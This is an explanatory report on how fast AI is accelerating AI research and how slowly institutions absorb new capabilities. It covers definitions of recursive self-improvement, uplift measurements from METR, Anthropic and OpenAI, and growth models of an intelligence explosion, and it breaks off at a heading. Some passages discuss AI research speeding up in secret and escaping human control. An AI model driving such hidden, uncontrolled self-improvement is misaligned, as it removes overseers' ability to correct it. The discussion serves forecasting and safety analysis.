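# How fast AI will speed up AI research, and how fast institutions will absorb new AI capabilities

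## Two speeds: AI progress and its uptake by institutions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. The most prominent AI systems today are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then write, program, answer questions and operate other software. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ("frontier") models and replace them every few months. How soon these models change life outside the companies depends on how fast AI-assisted research produces better models and how fast firms, governments and professions put them to use.

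People often mistake evidence of how fast AI is improving for evidence of how fast institutions are adopting it, and vice versa. A record score on a programming test doesn't show that any hospital has changed how it works, and the fact that a ministry still uses paper forms doesn't show that AI research has stalled.

### One model, two paths

An AI laboratory's researchers can use a new model the day it finishes training. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often work with new models before the public can. The report draws on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. One company employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he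 could have built himself.

Toner and colleagues give two reasons why these researchers get more from AI than most people do. The researchers built the model, so they know which tasks to give it and which to do themselves. They also know AI research better than any other work, so they develop and test new models with it in mind. A laboratory can also collect data on its own research far more easily than on running a hospital ward or a tax office.

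A hospital that wants to use the same model to draft discharge letters has to wait for its release, then go through steps that the laboratory can skip or shorten. The purchasing office compares suppliers and negotiates who is liable for errors. Lawyers check how patient data may be used, and engineers connect the model to the records system. Clinicians test it on the hospital's own cases, since good average results elsewhere are weak evidence of how it will perform on these patients. Staff must then learn when to trust a draft, and someone must decide who signs it. A ministry must also follow public tender rules, work within a budget fixed the year before, and give citizens some way to appeal. By the time either institution has finished, the laboratory may have replaced the model. Much of this caution is reasonable, because a bad output can do much more harm in a hospital than in a laboratory,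 where it usually means a failed experiment.

Adoption is the first use of a technology by a person or organisation, and diffusion is the spread of adoption and use through an economy or society. Absorption is harder, because it means reorganising work, rules and skills so that an institution benefits from what it has adopted. If every doctor in a hospital has a login for an AI model but letters still wait two days for a signature, the hospital has adopted the model without absorbing it. Absorption requires complementary investment, which is spending on process redesign, training, data and equipment. Without it, a new technology yields little.

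AI laboratories also have to adopt the AI they build, though they start from a better position than other institutions. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when AI can match human researchers at equal cost and when it has replaced them. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people in those jobs well after AI can do them.

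The economist Joseph Schumpeter is usually credited with dividing the life of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention is the first demonstration that something works, innovation is its first practical use, typically as a product, and diffusion is its later spread among users. With language models, a new training method may become a product within months, because one company controls both steps and can speed them up with money and staff. The company has much less control over diffusion, which depends on thousands of separate buyers, each with its own budget and rules.

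Economists also ask whether AI is a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who introduced the idea in the 1990s, gave such a technology three properties: many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity is a standard example. Much of the delay in adopting these technologies comes from the need for further inventions. Factory owners who bought electric motors still had to design better factories, just as a hospital that buys a language model has to work out a better way to discharge patients.

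### How laboratories make and measure a model

A new generation of models begins with experiments. Researchers try out changes to a network's design, data or training method, often on small models, and keep the changes that help. They collect and clean the data, then begin pretraining. The introductory guide *Understanding AI* compares pretraining to a loop that runs many times, slightly adjusting the network's parameters (its internal numbers) on each pass. In later training, the model attempts tasks and its attempts are scored. Toner and colleagues point out that this scoring, which once took human judgement, is now often done by another language model. Developers then test and release the new model.

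All of this uses computing power, or compute, of three kinds. Experimental compute is used for research trials, training compute for final training runs, and inference compute for running trained models, either for paying customers or for the laboratory's own research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, training compute and better algorithms together determine how capable an AI model is, while experimental and inference compute help researchers find those algorithms. A company can therefore have plenty of chips for one purpose and too few for another.

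Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same level with half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple version of this measure, the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The figure doesn't show how far the gains carry over to useful abilities, or whether the same methods save as much compute on very large models.

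The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research institute Epoch AI, measures the models themselves. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score per model. Readers can therefore compare an old model with a new one even after the old tests have become too easy for the new one. The index doesn't measure abilities that the benchmarks leave out.

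A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates it by comparing models' success on a set of tasks with the time skilled people take to do them. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The measure misses much of what Toner and colleagues call "messy" work, where the instructions are vague, other people are involved and success is hard to define.

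Hospitals and ministries do a lot of messy work and could not accept a 50% success rate. A rise in the ECI or in the time horizon shows that models can do more under test conditions. Finding out whether anyone has put the models to use requires other data, such as surveys, spending figures and records of work done.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument that AI could speed up its own development comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.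 He called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good also answered an objection from the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary ability would not be worth the money. But he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one at twice the cost. Until then, he expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and machines working very closely together, much as they do in AI laboratories in 2026.

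Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". He gives a reason to think that better designers would produce better machines, but the speed of the process depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. Suppose a machine designs twice as fast as its makers, but the next improvement takes four times the work. The second round then lasts twice as long as the first, and progress slows down even though every machine is better than the last. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made explicit the assumption that Good's argument needs, which is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) quotes Chalmers's passage, makes the same objection to Good, and adds that a shortage of some other input, such as compute or data, could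 also stop an explosion. How strong the feedback must be to overcome these drags can be worked out formally, and depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the others held fixed.

### The dispute over "recursive self-improvement"

Good's argument now usually travels under another name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, extended it in the 2000s and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. Since then people have used the term for quite different things:

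- Any feedback from existing models to the making of better ones. METR, in a note by two of the researchers behind the *Economics* paper, lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use it this way. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* has a related example from OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck, who said that GPT-5 "foreshadows" a loop in which one model helps to generate training data for the next.
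- A compounding rise in the productivity of AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this the "prosaic" version, according to Cunningham's survey of definitions.
- Feedback strong enough to make capabilities grow faster than exponentially, a sense that METR finds in the work of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.
- Full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, keeps the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Clark elsewhere calls this the "maximalist" version.
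- A system that rewrites itself. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this "hard" RSI: the new version keeps the old one's memories and goals but runs on a more efficient design. In the post's "easy" RSI, AI researchers replace human ones and go on to build other, better AI.
- A system that also gets better at judging improvement, so that later versions face a harder test. The article *Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term in this sense, and treats a system that improves against a fixed test as merely self-improving.

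Whether RSI has begun depends on which of these meanings is used. If any feedback counts, it began decades ago, when engineers started using software to build better software. On Anthropic's definition, "We are not there yet." The usage can shift within weeks. In May 2026, a column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to Anthropic's report that AI was "contributing to speeding up" AI research. A month later, Anthropic reserved the term for full autonomy in its own document. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that the field's vocabulary "conflates fundamentally different ambitions", from a model that revises its own answer to one that conducts AI research.

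The confusion makes it harder to set useful risk thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify such thresholds for AI systems with RSI capabilities. A threshold tied to any feedback at all would have been useless, because developers had already crossed it. One tied to full autonomy might not be crossed until progress had already sped up a great deal.

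METR and Cunningham et al. therefore avoid "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) as a technical term and ask how strong the feedback is. This approach also makes sense for forecasting in general, because forecasters can compare a rate with earlier rates without waiting for an event that may never have a clear date. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one distinct event and is, in an important sense, already under way.

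Acceleration here means that AI capabilities are improving faster than they did in an earlier period. Progress can be fast without accelerating. If the time horizon doubled every six months for ten years, it would become enormous, but the rate of doubling would stay the same. Acceleration can also have causes other than AI. A company may speed up simply because it buys twice as many chips and hires twice as many researchers.

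Self-sustaining acceleration is the narrower idea and the closest to Good's. It is acceleration that continues without growth in human researchers, compute or other outside inputs. It need not last forever, since the feedback can weaken as some input runs short. It is also much less extreme than an "intelligence explosion" as Cunningham and colleagues define it, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Toner and colleagues use that phrase more loosely to mean extremely rapid growth, so it needs a definition as much as RSI does.

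### Why the two speeds need a joint forecast

The time institutions have to prepare for a capability runs from when a laboratory first has it to when it has large effects outside the laboratory. Suppose forecasters expect a capability in 2030 and wide effects in 2036. Institutions would then have six years to write rules, train staff and fix weak points. If the capability still arrives in 2030 but its wide effects come in 2031, they would have only one year, and a forecast of AI research alone would not have shown this.

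Faster research also means that the same delay leaves an institution further behind. A hospital that needs three years to bring a model into routine use will be three generations behind if laboratories produce a new one every year, and nine behind if they produce one every four months. The model's developers would have abandoned it long before the hospital's staff finished testing it.

The length of the interval is disputed. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would also be good at most other things. Others expected each new field to require costly data and much trial and error, which would leave a lag in which governments could respond. But the lag would be of little use if nobody outside knew it had started, and participants saw a real possibility that research could speed up enormously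 in secret.

AI can cause harm quickly even when institutions adopt it slowly. A criminal can use it in a cyberattack without anyone's approval, while the hospital under attack may need approval from its procurement office and ethics committee before it can install a better defence. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that "societal structures" and safety research can keep up. Whether that option is worth its drawbacks depends on how fast the laboratories would otherwise move and how much the institutions could do with the extra time.

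## From faster tasks to faster research

Published figures for how much AI speeds up technical work range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a thirteenfold speedup. They differ partly because the models have improved and partly because the figures measure different things.

Suppose a researcher uses AI to write the code for an experiment. Her speed on that task is how quickly the code is ready. Her output is how much useful research she produces in a month from all her work, not just coding. The laboratory's research is everything its staff learn that month with the chips they have. The rate of capability progress is how fast the laboratory's models improve as a result. The gain usually shrinks at each step, so finishing the code five times faster may make the models improve only a little faster.

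Uplift is the ratio of what a person or team produces with AI to what they would produce without it, so a researcher with an uplift of 2 produces twice as much. People use the word for both individual researchers and whole laboratories, and the two numbers can differ widely.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel, so the other parts limit the gain. The same reasoning applies to a working week. If one kind of work takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the week's work as a whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

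Suppose a researcher spends 40% of a 40-hour week on coding, and AI makes coding five times faster. Her 16 hours of coding shrink to 3.2, while the other 24 hours don't change. She now does a week's work in 27.2 hours, which is 1.47 times faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, she would still need the 24 hours, so faster coding alone can't make her more than 1.67 times faster.

Further gains in coding speed add little. Speeding up coding tenfold instead of fivefold raises her overall speedup only from 1.47x to 1.56x. Keeping coding at fivefold and making everything else 1.5 times faster would raise it to 2.08x. AI can also create work. If she spends two extra hours a week checking AI-written code, her overall speedup from fivefold faster coding falls from 1.47x to 1.37x.

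The law assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work, but people change the mix when AI speeds up one part of it. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken much longer by hand, but it matters little to the project and she might never have built it without AI. AI therefore saves her a lot of time on the task but hardly speeds up her research. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff using the coding tool Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that it made the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on uplift and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

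A researcher's output can also rise by more than her time savings suggest, because AI may let her do valuable work that she could not have done otherwise.

### From one researcher to better models

Making every researcher in a laboratory twice as productive doesn't double the laboratory's research speed, because the researchers share the same chips. They may have ten ideas to test but only enough computing power to test six. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which a laboratory's speed-up is its gain in labour to the power 0.55 times its gain in compute to the power 0.45. These powers are elasticities, so with compute fixed, a 1% rise in researchers' productivity speeds up the laboratory's research by about 0.55%. Doubling their productivity would make research 1.46 times as fast, and they would need to be about 3.5 times as productive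 to make it twice as fast.

Colleagues can also slow each other down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had become a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and that staff were generating far more ideas and tools than they could pursue.

A speedup in research in turn produces a smaller speedup in model improvement, because much of that improvement comes from larger training runs. Suppose half of a company's yearly progress comes from research and half from extra training compute. Doubling the research would make its models improve 1.5 times as fast, or less if improvements became harder to find.

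### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known experiment on this subject is now mostly of historical interest, though its lesson about self-reports still holds. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Random assignment matters because developers would otherwise use AI on the tasks that suit it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

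Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR concluded that the experiment had largely stopped working, rather than that the effect was small.

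More developers than before refused to take part, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Holding back such tasks can make the trial underestimate the time AI saves. For example, if a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and does nothing for the rest, AI saves a quarter of the total time. If he withholds the five on which it helps, the trial finds no saving.

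METR also said that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 had probably driven away some people who would otherwise have accepted the rules. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents (programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, writing and running code as it goes) and did unrelated work while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect, and very weak evidence of its size.

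Because experiments had become so difficult, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. One value question was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Median answers to three value questions were between 1.4 and 2 times, while the median answer to the speed question was 3 times. The gap fits METR's expectation that people spend some of the time they save on less valuable tasks.

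Even the lower figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR approached by email replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

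The change in respondents' estimates over time deserves more weight than their level. The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025, 2 times in March 2026 and 2.5 times in March 2027. The 2025 figure is probably too high, at least if respondents resembled the developers whom AI was slowing down that spring. But if they exaggerated by the same factor in 2025 and 2026, the exaggeration cancels out, and their actual value gain still grew by a factor of about 1.5 over that year. That inference fails if enthusiasm grew faster than usefulness, which a survey alone cannot rule out.

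Anthropic's staff gave higher numbers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as with no AI. The question concerned projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded tasks like the dashboard, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still count such tasks. The respondents also work for the company that sells the model. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower and cites METR's findings as a reason.

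### Eight times the code

Counting code avoids errors from memory and flattery. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, where merging means adding code to the shared codebase after checks. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code volume has also surged outside the laboratories, reaching 275 million additions a week on the code-hosting site GitHub by mid-2026.

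Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. One of the company's own examples shows how hard it is to infer productivity from output. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but no manager would have assigned someone to them for four years, so they must have been worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

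Kwa estimated the researcher uplift from producing eight times as much code. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI gave no help with anything else, and that the elasticity of research with respect to code is 0.5, so that 1% more code yields 0.5% more research. Uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This is more than Amdahl's law would allow. With half the time spent on coding, the law limits the overall speedup to 2. The difference arises because the law assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without a matching increase in planning and analysis. But if that were true, researchers would have had no use for eight times the code. Either researchers can partly replace other work with code, for instance by running several quick experiments instead of debating which one to run, or they are writing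 a lot of code that does little for research.

Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, and the estimated uplift barely changed. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers must be coding about 23 times faster to have produced so much code in only 17% of their time, and the uplift is 2.75. If code replaces other work very easily, they are coding only 4.2 times faster but spending almost all their time on it, and the uplift is 3.07. This stability is partly luck, because the uplift varies least when code output has grown about 7.4 times, which happens to be close to 8.

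The weaker assumptions concern the code itself. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although that estimate is very uncertain. Dividing by this factor reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate of uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun. But if AI made the non-coding half of the job just 1.3 times faster, the original estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents and notes that others at METR disagree.

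The timing of the rise supports him to some extent. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then reached 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Wordier code can explain part of the first jump, but it doesn't explain the further tripling well unless the newer models wrote much wordier code still.

In Greenblatt's formula, a researcher uplift of 2.83 produces a laboratory speed-up of only 1.77. This is compatible with the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress.

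### AI's share of the work

Laboratories have also begun to publish how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026. It uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does the work with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

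Anthropic drew these figures from its internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the tasks. A model may overrate work that it or a similar model did. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. Slack messages may also poorly reflect work that people do alone or discuss in person. But if Anthropic keeps the rater and the method fixed, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for a constant bias to explain.

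The index cannot be converted into uplift. If the 26% were a share of working hours, and Claude did that work without supervision, removing those hours would make the whole only 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

OpenAI published two reports on its own research in the autumn of 2026. The September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Fortune (2026) described this as "more than three days of research output",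 but the figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve, and agents can spend hours working from a mistaken assumption.

The same report recorded more experiments per researcher than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had grown too, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

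The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gave success rates for agents working on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied widely with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
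| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An average over such different tasks depends heavily on which ones researchers delegate, and that changed during the year. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that this change may explain part of the improvement. The success rate rises as researchers learn which tasks suit an agent and falls as they delegate harder ones, and it's unclear which effect was stronger. Still, the rate doubled for the shorter tasks and rose even faster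 for the longer ones, which would be odd if the agents had not improved.

Failed attempts also take up researchers' time. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A researcher who does not know which results are sound has to check all of them.

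OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team of 60 with agents is worth a team of 100 without them, the implied uplift per person is 1.67x. The true uplift may be lower, because a team that loses 40% of its members usually loses its least productive work first. These trades were hypothetical, but the uplift they imply is within the range of answers to METR's questions about value and well below most claims about speed.

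By October the agents' running time had reached 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, about 11 times the level in May. The models improved nowhere near 11 times as fast as before. OpenAI's internal capability index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its own index since September 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so the small difference between these rates may not be meaningful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the pace of progress at Anthropic directly, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

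### Choosing what to work on

Agents do best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of these speed-ups depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that nobody should expect such gains in real training runs.

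A harder test involved an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

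To test judgement more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

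These percentages cannot show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, rates of 64% and 20% mean that a model would make the better choice more often than the researcher only if the researcher chose badly in over two-thirds of all moments. Researchers also don't know at the time whether they are choosing badly. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that the newer model has better judgement than the older one, since both were tested on the same moments, although a judge from the same family of models could favour the newer model's style.

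OpenAI's researchers similarly credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. These accounts rely on memory, and people may remember their own contributions more easily than a program's. Infobae reported that one researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

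## When faster research becomes self-sustaining

Better AI models speed up the research that produces the next models. This loop could accelerate without further outside help, or it could fade, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists faced the same problem long before AI, since scientific knowledge also helps people discover more. Researchers who study AI progress have borrowed the economists' standard model.

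### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. Applied to AI, its central equation is:

rate of discovery = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour, A is algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of discovery is how much A increases in, say, a month. The exponents are elasticities.

λ (lambda) is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when a laboratory adds 1% more research labour. With λ at 0.6, doubling the staff makes discovery only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

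β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β were 0, a laboratory with a fixed staff would improve its algorithms by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage falls as the easy improvements run out. With β at 0.4 and a fixed staff, each doubling of A takes 32% longer than the one before. To stop the slowdown when λ is 0.6, the laboratory would need 59% more researchers for every doubling.

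In most industries, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing this in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same is true there, as long as AI does none of the research.

### Adding AI to the equation

The equation already contains one feedback loop, since the algorithms a laboratory has affect how fast it finds new ones. AI adds another, because better algorithms make models more capable for the same training compute, and more capable models do more research.

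Elasticities multiply along a chain like this. If 1% more efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.25% to research effort, then 1% more efficiency adds 0.5% to research effort. The overall elasticity, m, is 0.5 in this example. Research effort means combined human and AI work, and it replaces L in the equation.

A 1% rise in A now changes the rate of discovery in two ways: directly, by (1 − β)%, and through AI, by (λ × m)%. Progress speeds up by itself if the total is more than 1%:

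(1 − β) + λ × m > 1

The threshold is 1 because A's percentage growth is the rate of discovery divided by A. If A rises by 1% and the rate of discovery rises by more than 1%, A grows by a larger percentage next month than this month.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 again, an m of 0.5 makes the total 0.9 and progress fades. The algorithms still improve, but each doubling of A takes about 7% longer than the last. If m is 1, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If m is exactly two-thirds, the total is 1 and progress stays steady, though a real laboratory would be unlikely to stay at that value for long.

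The condition has a simpler form. Subtracting (1 − β) from both sides and dividing by β gives:

(λ / β) × m > 1

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Over the long run, doubling research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r, so if r is 1.5, twice the effort yields 2.8 times the efficiency.

### Full automation with a fixed number of chips

Researchers most often discuss the case in which AI does all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could speed up progress even if an AI company never bought another chip. The size of the research workforce then depends on how many copies of the AI the company can run. A method that halves the compute needed to run each copy doubles the workforce. The larger workforce then finds the next such method sooner.

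That workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute can produce about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models, and that OpenAI would use all its inference compute for research, leaving none for customers.

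In their model, research effort grows in step with A, so m equals 1 and research accelerates if r is above 1. Effort does grow in step with A if the gains come from running models more efficiently, because twice the efficiency means twice as many copies. If the gains come from more efficient training, the company gets a smarter model instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Nobody knows how many average researchers equal one who is twice as clever.

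When m is 1, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The table shows how long successive doublings of A would take if the first took 12 months.

| λ | β | r | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 |

In the first row, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and in the second, each takes about 15% more. The third row has the same r as the first, but each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. So r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. A forecaster who knows only r can't tell whether an acceleration would take two years or ten.

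### Automation, acceleration and explosion

A laboratory could fully automate its research without speeding it up. If AI could do the same work as its researchers at the same cost, the laboratory could replace all of them and still get the same amount of research, so its models would keep improving at the same rate.

More probably, automation would add a great deal of research effort at once. Progress would then accelerate, but the acceleration might not sustain itself. Even with r below 1, the temporary speed-up could be large. Suppose that A doubled every 12 months before automation and that the first doubling afterwards takes 4 months. If r is 0.75, as in the second row of the table, each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so the ninth takes about 12 months again. The first eight doublings make the laboratory's algorithms 256 times as efficient and take about four and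 a half years, instead of eight.

Acceleration could become self-sustaining while people still do part of the research. With r at 1.5, this happens once m passes two-thirds.

Self-sustaining acceleration also does not have to become an intelligence explosion, the term Chan and colleagues use for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. If λ were 0.6 and β 0.58, r would be just above 1 and progress would speed up by itself, but A would have to double 50 times before the pace doubled. The laboratory would probably reach some physical limit long before that.

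Cunningham and colleagues prefer a stricter definition of an explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Under that definition, any total elasticity that stayed above 1 by a fixed margin would eventually produce an explosion, but elasticities can change. They describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of model training but not another. If training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI keeps halving the compute needed for the second, the total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5. It always stays above 50, so efficiency never quite doubles, even if progress on the second step keeps accelerating. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

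### Is r above 1?

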